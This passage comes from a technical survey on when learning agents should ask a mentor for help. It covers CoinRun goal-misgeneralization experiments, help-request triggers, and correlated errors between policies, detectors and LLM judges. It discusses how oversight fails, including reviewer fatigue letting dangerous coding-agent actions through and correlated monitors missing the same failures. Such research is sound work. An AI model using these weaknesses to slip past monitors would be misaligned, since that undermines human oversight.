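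Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue with 125 coding-agent actions. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. These results follow directly from the assumed fatigue, so they don't show what rate would be best for real reviewers. They do show that a lower threshold, which sends more actions for review, can make an agent less safe.

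### When to call, and when to hand back control

Requiring several high scores in a short period can reduce false alarms. If each score independently had a 1% chance of being a false alarm, four high scores out of five would occur by chance about once in 20 million windows. Real scores are strongly correlated, so the gain is much smaller, but it can still matter. When Römer and colleagues used single-step scores instead of sums over recent steps, their detector flagged most successful runs.

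*Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (Sun, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a robot policy that calls GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, when four out of five consecutive scores are above a threshold. The scores come from a small network that reads the policy's features and was trained on examples of failure, so it isn't an anomaly detector, but the same timing rules would work for one. The policy produces a new score every five actions, so at least 15 actions pass between the first high score and the fourth. To avoid this delay in urgent cases, the system calls Astra immediately if a single score is above a second, higher threshold.

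The system called on Astra in 61 of 200 simulated episodes, and Astra handed control straight back in 48 of those. All 139 episodes without a call succeeded, so the trigger missed no failures. The combined system ran at 2.58 steps per second, compared with 8.25 for the policy alone.

Overall success rose only from 95.5% to 97.5%, partly because the mentor was fallible. Astra acted in 13 episodes, and 8 of them succeeded. The policy alone succeeded in 51% of trials that started from the states just before Astra acted.

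The system also needs a rule for ending the mentor's turn. In the CoinRun loop, the mentor keeps control only while the score stays above the threshold, so control could switch back and forth at every step if the score hovers near the threshold. *LazyDAgger* (2021), a method for teaching robots through human interventions, uses the number of such switches to measure the supervisor's burden. It reduced them by up to 79% compared with an earlier method.

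Using two thresholds reduces switching between the policy and its helper. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating World Action Models*, estimate a robot policy's probability of success and call a stronger agent when it drops below one threshold. They return control to the policy only when the probability reaches a second threshold that is at least as high. When the agent was allowed to handle 30% of the work, this system cut one policy's failures by 57.6%, compared with 16.3% for calls at random times. With an anomaly score, the mentor would instead take over when the score rises above a high threshold and return control when it falls below a lower one.

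A low anomaly score is a questionable reason to hand back control, though. In a permanently changed environment, the score may never fall, so the mentor would never hand back control. The score can also fall too early. In CoinRun, a mentor might move the agent past an odd-looking part of the level, after which the features look normal and the policy runs past the coin. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses a stricter rule. It calls the human when the situation is unfamiliar or the risk of failure is high, but returns control only when the robot's risk is low and its proposed action is close to the human's. This would catch the wrong goal in CoinRun whenever that goal and the intended one require different moves, but the mentor has to keep acting while the system compares their actions.

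### A complete loop on a robot arm

The mentor doesn't have to take control at all. In *Adapting by Analogy*, Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy (2025), in *Adapting by Analogy*, built a robot that asks for a verbal instruction and then continues with its existing policy. A robot that has learned to put pens in a cup can handle a pencil this way:

1. The policy's encoder turns the camera images into features, and the detector measures their cosine similarity to the features of the training observations. Low similarity triggers a request.
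2. The expert gives an instruction such as "match pencils with pens".
3. The system looks for training images in which the arm was in a similar position, and ranks them by how well the pens in them line up with the pencil.
4. It checks which actions the policy would take for the best matches. If they fall into several different groups, such as two ways of dropping the object, it asks the expert to refine the instruction.
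5. Once the actions mostly agree, the system averages the features of the best matches and gives the policy that average in place of the features of the real scene. The policy then acts as if it were holding a pen.

The experiments covered two tasks, sweeping trash to the correct side and putting objects in a cup, with ten runs per condition. With new objects, the method raised the success rate by 76 percentage points on both tasks compared with the policy alone. Without the expert's instruction, when the system picked the matching images by similarity in the policy's features, it succeeded in only 33% of the sweeping runs with new objects and in none of the cup runs.

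The requests were less selective than those results might suggest. The robot asked 3.8 times per run when sweeping crumpled paper, which it had seen in training, and 5.2 times when sweeping Doritos, which it hadn't. These counts include requests for refinement, so they don't measure the detector alone, but an expert would still be asked for help often on familiar objects. The method also assumes that some familiar behaviour will work in the new situation. If none does, an expert who can only supply analogies can't help.

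### What the theory of asking proves

None of these systems has a proof that asking for help keeps the agent safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a result of this kind for an agent that starts with no knowledge and can make irreversible errors. Without help, no such guarantee is possible, because if one of two unknown actions leads to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward, the agent can't find out which is which without risking permanent low reward.

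The measure of performance is regret, the difference between the total reward the mentor would expect from the same starting point and the total the agent expects. The mentor and agent are compared on separate histories, so a crash at step 10 counts against the agent for every later step. By the theorem, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so both approach zero per step. The agent therefore ends up performing nearly as well as the mentor while rarely asking. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), covered only avoiding catastrophe.

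The algorithm is similar to the nearest-neighbour detector. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the nearest unfamiliar state in which it has asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If that state is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ from the current one, the agent asks for help, follows the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random moments to give the learning algorithm more examples.

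This works because of an assumption called local generalization. Let $\mu(s, a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi_m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. For some constant $L$ and any two states,

$$|\mu(s, \pi_m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi_m(s'))| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

This assumption means that an action the mentor took in a similar state is almost as safe in the current state as the action the mentor would take now. A wrong action in a familiar state then adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe. The number of questions is limited because stored states for the same action are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, and a bounded space can hold only a limited number of such states. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state and knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's.

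How many stored states fit depends heavily on the number of dimensions $n$. The bound on questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, it allows the following share of a million steps:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 512 | 99% |

These are worst-case limits for an agent that starts with no training data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that initial data could improve them a lot. For a policy with hundreds of features, the theorem shows that asking for help can work in principle, but it gives almost no practical assurance about how often the agent would ask.

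The choice of distance matters even more. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm need different treatment, but an encoding that uses only size puts them close together. A better encoding would put them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this encoding, but it needs accurate distances in it. Plaut and colleagues compare having these distances to having a perfect OOD detector. They also report that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a simple class of policies.

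Suppose the agent measures distance in its policy's features. Let $s'$ be a CoinRun screen with the coin at the wall and $s$ the same screen with the coin moved, and suppose $\phi(s) = \phi(s')$. The distance between the two screens is then zero, so the assumption requires the mentor's action for the old coin position to be exactly as good for the new one. If it isn't, no value of $L$ makes the assumption true, and the theorem doesn't apply.

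The problem is milder when the features retain a difference only faintly. If two screens are 0.001 apart but the wrong action raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.5, $L$ must be at least 500. To keep the added risk per error below 0.01, $\varepsilon$ must then be under 0.00002, and the agent would ask about almost everything.

The random questions are the only part of the algorithm that doesn't depend on distance. Some would be asked on levels with a moved coin, where the mentor's answer would show that the policy is going the wrong way. Designers could use these questions to find failures that no threshold on the score can expose. But a policy that chooses its actions from the same features couldn't learn to treat the two screens differently, so the designers would also have to change the features.

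## What happened when agents asked on the strength of their own representations?

Experiments can test whether a policy's features leave out a moved coin. Trinh and colleagues believe their experiments were the first to test asking for help under goal misgeneralization. They trained both the CoinRun agent and its mentor with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In each experiment the agent played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and its score depended only on whether it reached the coin.

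The score did not penalize asking for help, because the value of a supervisor's time relative to the harm of an error varies widely between applications. Trinh and colleagues instead compared triggers at equal asking rates. If two triggers each call the mentor on 10% of steps, the one that gets the agent to the coin more often is calling at better moments.

### Requests that came too late

Five of the triggers used the policy's uncertainty about its next action. Three fired on a low maximum probability, a low maximum logit and a high entropy, respectively. The other two fired on a low probability and a low logit for the action the agent sampled.

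With any of the five, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. The five did not differ significantly. But the agent asked mostly when it had reached the right-hand wall, and hardly ever when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realizes at the wall that the coin is missing. A simpler explanation is that touching the coin ended every training level, so the policy rarely experienced being beside the wall with the level still running. Its action probabilities there may be uncertain only because training did little to shape them. In *CoinRun*, a standard agent kept jumping against that wall forever, with the coin visible behind it. Under either explanation, the agent asks for help only after the error, so the request would be useless in a task where errors are irreversible.

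When the threshold was the 20th percentile of the scores from training levels, the agent asked on close to 20% of steps in the levels with moved coins, and the asking rate matched other percentiles about as closely. The policy was therefore uncertain about as often with moved coins as with coins in the usual place, so monitoring only the overall asking rate would not have revealed the change.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from a fixed centre. They hoped it would flag a misplaced coin as soon as it appeared. One detector took screen images as input, and another took the policy's penultimate-layer features. At equal asking rates, the detector on features clearly outperformed the uncertainty triggers, while the detector on images barely outperformed them.

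### Asking at random

Outperforming an agent without help is easy when the mentor knows how to reach the coin. A better comparison is an agent that asks with a fixed probability at every step, whatever is on the screen. This random baseline significantly outperformed all five uncertainty triggers and did about as well as the Deep SVDD detectors.

The detector on the policy's features came closest to the random baseline, and its requests were also spread throughout the level. Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the misplaced coin.

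Random asking probably does well because some of its requests come early. Suppose a level takes 200 steps and the coin is on the screen for 40 of them. An agent that asks at random on 10% of steps gets four mentor moves on average while the coin is visible, and has a 1.5% chance of getting none. A trigger that makes its 20 requests at the right-hand wall gets no mentor moves while the coin is visible, unless the coin is near the wall.

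Trinh and colleagues answer "mostly yes" to whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization, with substantial weaknesses in the current methods. That seems fair about the value of having a mentor, but it is too generous about the triggers, because none of them was clearly better than chance at timing requests for help. Small differences between triggers also mean little, since a success rate near 70% over 1,000 levels has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points.

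The experiment also reduced the value of good timing. Each request handed over control for only one move, so a detector that flagged the coin only when it first appeared would have helped little. Trinh and colleagues list longer handovers as future work.

### Two triggers trained on the test levels

The random baseline might have done well because better timing could add little. To test this, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two triggers directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, these triggers chose between the policy's action and the mentor's. The researchers call them skylines because they indicate how good a trigger could be. They stress that skylines aren't usable in practice, since a designer who could train on the test levels could also retrain the agent.

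One of these reference triggers used the screen image and the other used the policy's features. Both did far better than every other method and outperformed the mentor playing alone. A trigger that always called the mentor would only have matched it, so the original policy must have been the better choice on some steps, perhaps because it was better at ordinary running and jumping.

| Trigger | Input | Trained on moved coins? | Success at equal asking rates |
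|---|---|---|---|
| Five uncertainty scores | Action probabilities or logits | No | Better than no help, worse than random |
| Deep SVDD | Screen image | No | Barely better than the uncertainty scores |
| Deep SVDD | Policy's features | No | About the same as random |
| Reference trigger | Screen image | Yes | Far better than random |
| Reference trigger | Policy's features | Yes | Far better than random |

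The two reference triggers called the mentor in very different situations. The trigger that read images did so on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and 0% without it. The trigger that read the policy's features did so on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This second trigger tended to call the mentor near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump.

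Trinh and colleagues found that the coin was often on a ledge in the training data for the reference triggers, so asking near ledges is a good strategy for a trigger that can't detect coins. They suggest that the uncertainty triggers and the detector on features failed because the policy's features do not capture the coin's existence.

### Do the features represent the coin?

This inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The reference trigger on features could use any information that raised its reward, and it might have relied on ledges because they were easier to learn from, even if the features also contained a faint coin signal.

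The asking rates also don't show whether the coin affects the features. Even if it had no effect, the trigger could ask at different rates with and without the coin, because the two sets of screens differ in other ways. But if coins are often on ledges and the trigger asks near ledges, we would expect more requests with the coin present, and there were fewer than half as many as without it. This could be because most ledges are on screens without a coin, or because the trigger responds to the coin by asking less, and the published rates can't distinguish the two.

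The success of this reference trigger shows that the policy's features contained enough information for excellent timing, at least for a trigger trained on the right levels. So missing information can't be the whole reason that Deep SVDD did no better than chance. Deep SVDD also had no way to distinguish the differences between screens that mattered from those that didn't.

A probe would be a more direct test. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes to study what an agent represents when it plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations $h$. For each class $k$ it computes a score

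$$l_k = w_k^\top h$$

and picks the class with the highest one. Only the weights $w_k$ are trained, and the network itself stays fixed.

For CoinRun, the test could run like this:

1. Draw each of several thousand screens twice, once with a coin in the middle of the level and once with the coin erased. Ledges, enemies and background are then identical within each pair.
2. Record the policy's penultimate-layer features for both versions. If they are the same in every pair, the policy's features are blind to the coin.
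3. If they differ, train a linear probe on some of the levels to tell the two versions apart, and measure its accuracy on the others.

Trinh and colleagues report no such probe. If one failed to detect the coin, the features might still encode it in a way that a linear classifier can't read. Even if a probe succeeded, an anomaly detector might not find the coin. Suppose a policy has 512 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1 on normal screens, and a misplaced coin shifts them by two standard deviations in one direction. A probe that learned this direction would have an AUROC of 0.92. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the variation in all 512 directions, so on normal screens it averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32. The coin adds only 4 to that average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.54.

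Deep SVDD computes a different distance but has the same difficulty detecting a small signal among many irrelevant ones. The CoinRun results would look much the same whether the features contained a faint trace of the coin or none.

### Evidence from other CoinRun agents

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that a CoinRun agent had a feature that responded strongly to coins. They trained the agent on the original version of the game for about 2 billion steps. They then grouped the channels of the agent's third convolutional layer into a few combined features and looked at which patches of the screen activated each one most strongly.

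They also estimated how much each feature contributed to the agent's value function, its estimate of the chance of completing the level. Coins usually raised this estimate. At one point, it jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin.

This is good evidence that a CoinRun agent can represent coins in some layer, but it does not directly contradict Trinh and colleagues. The coin feature was in a middle layer, with two more convolutional layers and two dense layers before the outputs. Trinh's detector read only the penultimate layer, where the coin signal may already be lost or mixed with others. Hilton and colleagues had also redesigned the network to make it easier to interpret, using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12, which concentrated the object features in one layer. They found the features in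 other layers much harder to interpret.

The coins Hilton and colleagues studied were also in their usual place, at the end of the level. They point out that a long wall appears there in every level too, so the effects of the coin and the wall are hard to separate. In their toy example, the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both work equally well in training, but a coin on its own would add 1% in the first case and 3% in the second.

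An agent with a coin feature can still ignore coins. On levels where the coin had been moved, Hilton's published model also ran to the right-hand end unless it happened to hit the coin on the way, although those levels came from a slightly different version of the game. The feature analysis also changes on such levels, with coins appearing in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no feature seeming to detect coins regardless of context.

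Langosco and colleagues' results are mixed on whether the features represent the coin. In one result, the critic's output did not depend on whether a coin was visible. This is consistent with the coin being missing from the features, but the features could also represent the coin without affecting the critic's output.

They also calculated how often a policy would miss a moved coin if it could not see the coin, counting accidental contact as success. Agents that had only trained with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that. If the difference is real, seeing the coin must sometimes have changed what those agents did. The policy computes its actions from its penultimate layer, so the coin must have affected that layer.

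All this fits a weak signal that depends on context better than it fits no signal. However, the evidence comes from other agents, and networks trained separately may represent the coin differently, so Trinh's agent could still not represent it at all.

Hilton and colleagues also used a method that could show whether a policy acts on such a signal. They edited the network's weights to remove the direction in its activations that corresponded to buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles. The edit raised the share of levels that the agent failed because of a buzzsaw from 0.37% to 12.76% and had no measurable effect on its other abilities. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. They did not edit out coins, but doing so on levels with moved coins would show whether the coin feature affects the policy's path, although a null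 result could again mean that the network detects coins in another way.

### A comparison across 19 environments

One game with one kind of shift can't show whether such triggers usually fail. Danesh and colleagues therefore built a benchmark for choosing whether an agent or a mentor should act. They trained and tested more than 2,600 triggers, using 23 methods in 19 environments (3 gridworlds, 11 video games and 5 simulated robot tasks). The final version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls the problem YRC-0. YRC stands for yielding and requesting control, and the zero means that the agent never interacts with the mentor in training.

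Unlike the CoinRun experiment, the benchmark puts a price on help. On each step where the mentor acts, the reward becomes

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar R$$

Each step of help subtracts a penalty of $\alpha \bar R$ from the agent's reward, where $\bar R$ is the mentor's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the mentor earns 10 points in 100 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an agent that earns 10 points with 40 steps of help ends up with 10 − 40 × 0.05 = 8. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that leaves every step to the mentor ends up with about zero. The final score combines the results at several values of $\alpha$.

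Choosing a threshold is difficult because a policy that has mastered its training levels gains nothing from asking for help on them. Danesh and colleagues simulate the problem by having a partly trained copy of the policy act as the agent, with the full policy as its mentor. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best result came from a method that used this simulation. The simulation requires a rough idea of how badly the policy will perform after the shift, and the researchers excluded environments where they couldn't build a suitable copy.

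No method was the best in more than three environments. Asking at random, with the probability chosen in the simulation, again did surprisingly well and outperformed more sophisticated methods in several environments. The random baseline's success was therefore not limited to CoinRun, and any new trigger should have to beat it.

Scores from the policy's output, such as entropy and energy, did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. In Trinh's CoinRun experiment, Deep SVDD on features had done better than the output scores. The results may differ because the two experiments used different kinds of shift. In the benchmark's version of CoinRun, the agent moves from easy levels to hard ones, and the coin stays in its usual place. An agent may well be uncertain when it faces a jump it can't make, but it can remain confident while pursuing the wrong goal, right up to the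 wall at the end of the level. The benchmark therefore tests mainly for lost capability, and its results are not evidence that output scores can detect a misgeneralized goal.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to anomaly detection, because Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with a software library's default settings and did no tuning. Their appendix also reverses its rule, with the mentor taking over when the anomaly score is below the threshold. The main text states the rule correctly, so this may be a writing error. If the code followed the appendix, the Deep SVDD results would be close to meaningless.

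Some triggers worked well. In a gridworld where the agent must get past deadly lava, an output score and Deep SVDD on the policy's features and action probabilities came closest to the reference trigger. The highest logit matched the reference trigger in another gridworld, where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, and output scores also matched it in a climbing game. The robot tasks were much harder. Even on box packing, the robot task with the smallest gap, the best practical method scored 0.73, while the worst reference trigger scored 0.83.

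### Is the problem the features or the detector?

Danesh and colleagues tried to find the weakness by replacing one part of each method at a time. Choosing the threshold under the real test conditions made little difference except in CoinRun and one other game. Replacing the whole trigger with a neural network trained on the test environment greatly improved performance in 10 of 19 environments. They conclude that thresholds on a single score are too simple and that researchers should consider more complex triggers in future.

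I would be a mistake to attribute the whole improvement to complexity, though.

The replacement network had also practised with the mentor on the test levels, so it had information that no practical trigger would have. A complex trigger without that practice might do no better than a threshold.

In 15 of the 19 environments, reference triggers that could read the raw observation did better than those limited to the policy's features or outputs. The advantage was clear in the video games and robot tasks and smaller in the gridworlds, where the observations are simple enough for the policy's features to capture most of what matters. Danesh and colleagues infer that a policy trained only to act alone doesn't learn useful, easily extracted information about uncertainty.

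Together with the CoinRun results, these findings are mixed on whether a detector should use raw observations or the policy's features. Triggers trained on the test conditions usually did better with raw observations, which contain all the information in the policy's features and more. But Deep SVDD, trained only on normal data, did better on the policy's features than on CoinRun's raw images. The coin is visible in those images, but nothing in the normal data shows that it matters more than the rest of the image.

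Some later work avoids the problem by changing the training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that once designers have found levels where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour, they can train the agent on them. It suggests that other assumptions may be needed if no level available before deployment separates the two goals, and cites Trinh and colleagues' work as an example. Asking for help is therefore most relevant when designers can't get better training data, but in those cases nobody can check in advance whether the trigger will fire.

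*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) replaces the mentor with a set of small correction networks, each trained for one known family of shifts. When the detector assigns the current situation to a family $c$, the matching network adds a correction to the policy's action:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + \Delta a_t^{(c)}$$

If the detector classes the situation as normal, the policy's action goes ahead unchanged. The main policy stays active throughout, which limits how much a false alarm can disrupt ordinary behaviour. The method does not help when the detector classes a moved coin as normal, and it has no dedicated correction network for shifts outside the known families.

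## What would it mean for a detector to be independent of the policy's failures?

The Deep SVDD detectors in the CoinRun experiment had their own weights and training objective, yet they timed their requests for help no better than chance. So building a detector separately isn't enough. Safety also depends on statistical independence, meaning that the detector doesn't tend to miss the same cases the policy gets wrong.

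Let $F$ be the event that the policy fails on a case, and $M$ the event that the detector raises no flag. The rate of silent failure is

$$P(F \text{ and } M) = P(F)\,P(M \mid F)$$

The events are independent if $P(M \mid F) = P(M)$, which means that the detector is as likely to stay silent when the policy fails as at any other time. Take 100,000 unfamiliar situations in which the policy fails 1% of the time, and two detectors that each miss 10% of the situations overall:

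| Detector | Misses among the 1,000 failures | Misses among the other 99,000 | Average miss rate | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the policy | 100 (10%) | 9,900 (10%) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tends to miss the policy's failures | 600 (60%) | 9,400 (9.5%) | 10% | 0.6% |

Both detectors would have the same detection rate on a benchmark of unfamiliar inputs, although the second misses six times as many failures, because failures are such a small share of the cases that they barely affect the average. The relevant number is the conditional miss rate, $P(M \mid F)$.

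Independence isn't the best possible result, either. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the policy fails on input $x$, and $m(x)$ the probability that the detector misses it. If chance affects the two separately on any given input, then

$$P(F \text{ and } M) = E[f]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(f, m)$$

The covariance is 0 for the first detector and 0.005 for the second. A good detector has a negative covariance, because its miss rate is lowest where the policy fails most often. A trigger that asks at random is independent of the policy's failures, so its covariance is zero, but it is not very useful. The uncertainty triggers in CoinRun did worse than random asking.

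### Common causes

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several components. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

A policy and its detector can share several such causes. If they use the same camera, neither can see an object outside its view. If they learn from the same data, in which the coin is always beside the wall, neither has examples that separate the coin from the wall. If they have the same training objective, both may discard details that don't help with it. A detector that reads the policy's features also loses whatever those features omit. A separately trained encoder avoids relying on the policy's features, and perhaps avoids the shared data and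 objective too. But it still receives the same image, and some images are hard for any model.

Hard inputs alone can produce strong dependence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain this with a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program fails on input $x$, if the program is a random draw from all those that a development process might produce. Two programs drawn separately then both fail with probability

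$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

In their worked example, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the model both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. Once one program has failed, the other fails 64% of the time. By design, the programs share no code or errors, and the whole effect comes from some inputs being harder than others.

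If the two programs come from different development processes, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative when the processes have trouble with different inputs. Aircraft designers aim for this kind of difference by measuring altitude with instruments based on different physical principles. Much of this theory concerns duplicate programs, but Popov and Strigini (2010) show in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* that the same difficulties apply, in a somewhat subtler form, to a main program with a separate error checker.

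### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the majority output. The method's reliability calculations assume that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson wanted to test this assumption.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted program.

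The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, which is 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The counts for individual pairs show how far a conditional failure rate can be from the average. Program 20 failed on only 936 inputs, less than 0.1% of the total. But it failed on all 323 inputs where program 8, from the other university, failed, so it could not have corrected any of program 8's errors. It gave the correct answer on all 53 inputs where program 9 failed.

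Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The experiment covered only one short program written by students, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Five agent systems produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. On 429 of a million inputs, two or more programs failed together, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs had the same bug. They computed the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. In 158 pairs of programs by different agents,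 both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Dependence reduces the value of a second opinion but does not necessarily remove it. Redundancy still helped in both experiments. Majority votes among three of the agents' programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. For the students' programs, Littlewood and colleagues report that such votes were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

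### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Language models provide the largest body of evidence on this, because many companies have trained them separately and tested them on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

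Pairs of models from the same company agreed more on both sets of questions, and so did pairs with the same base architecture where the researchers had that information. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. However, this measure only includes questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the probability that the second model errs when the first does. The agreement is better evidence that the errors have common causes.

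Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They start from an earlier measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models match, meaning both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 90%, then $\kappa = 0.08/0.18 \approx 0.44$. They are then both wrong on 5% of questions, so the second model misses half of the first one's errors instead of the tenth expected under independence.

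Goel and colleagues' metric extends this by using the models' answer probabilities and counting different wrong answers as disagreement. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, each misses a fraction $e + \rho(1-e)$ of the other's errors. With $e = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.56$, that would be about 60%.

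The correlation between these leading models and weaker open-weight ones was only 0.07, but low correlation is easy to achieve with an inaccurate checker, and the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time. A similar calculation suggests that they would still miss roughly 45% of a leading model's errors and raise far more false alarms.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 among three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among people. Surprising outcomes may explain part of this correlation, since they make every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

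Nobody has separated the causes well. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for item difficulty left the correlation almost unchanged on one dataset and lowered it slightly on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model. It lists overly literal reading, unstated conventions and similar training among the possible reasons, but its data can't distinguish them.

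Using different models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would allow, compared with less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

An anomaly detector performs a different task from the policy, so its correlation with the policy's errors could be higher or lower than these figures. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that separate training makes errors independent, but we need experiments with particular encoders to measure how large the problem is for agents.

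### Combining two detectors

A designer can also run two detectors and call the mentor when either one raises a flag, or only when both do. Suppose each detector misses 20% of the policy's failures and flags 5% of the cases the policy handles correctly. The table compares independent detectors with a pair whose misses and false alarms each have a correlation of 0.5:

| Rule | Correlation | Missed failures | False alarms |
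|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | – | 20% | 5% |
| Either | 0 | 4% | 9.8% |
| Either | 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% |
| Both | 0 | 36% | 0.3% |
| Both | 0.5 | 28% | 2.6% |

With "either", a failure goes unflagged only if both detectors miss it. This happens with probability $m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$, where $m$ is each detector's miss rate on the policy's failures and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Correlation therefore triples the misses from 4% to 12%, although it also makes some false alarms overlap. With "both", correlation mainly does harm by increasing false alarms about tenfold.

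Asking for help when either detector fires also means asking more often, so comparing this rule with a single detector is a little unfair. Lowering the single detector's threshold would catch more failures too, so a second detector is worth adding only if the pair catches more at the same false alarm rate.

Correlated errors also limit the benefit of larger groups. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A system that asked a person whenever any two models disagreed would therefore let a unanimous wrong answer through on at most 1.6% of questions,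 but it would also ask every time one weak model made a mistake.

### Measuring dependence on the policy's own failures

A conditional miss rate describes one detector paired with one policy, so it can change when the policy does. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a neural network that drove a simulated car. Their safety monitor was a conventional program that braked when it detected an obstacle, using a laser sensor that the driving network didn't have. The monitor therefore differed from the network in both method and input.

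They saved five versions of the driver during training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the crashes with the monitor switched on to find out how many it could prevent. In the lightest traffic, the second and fifth versions compared like this:

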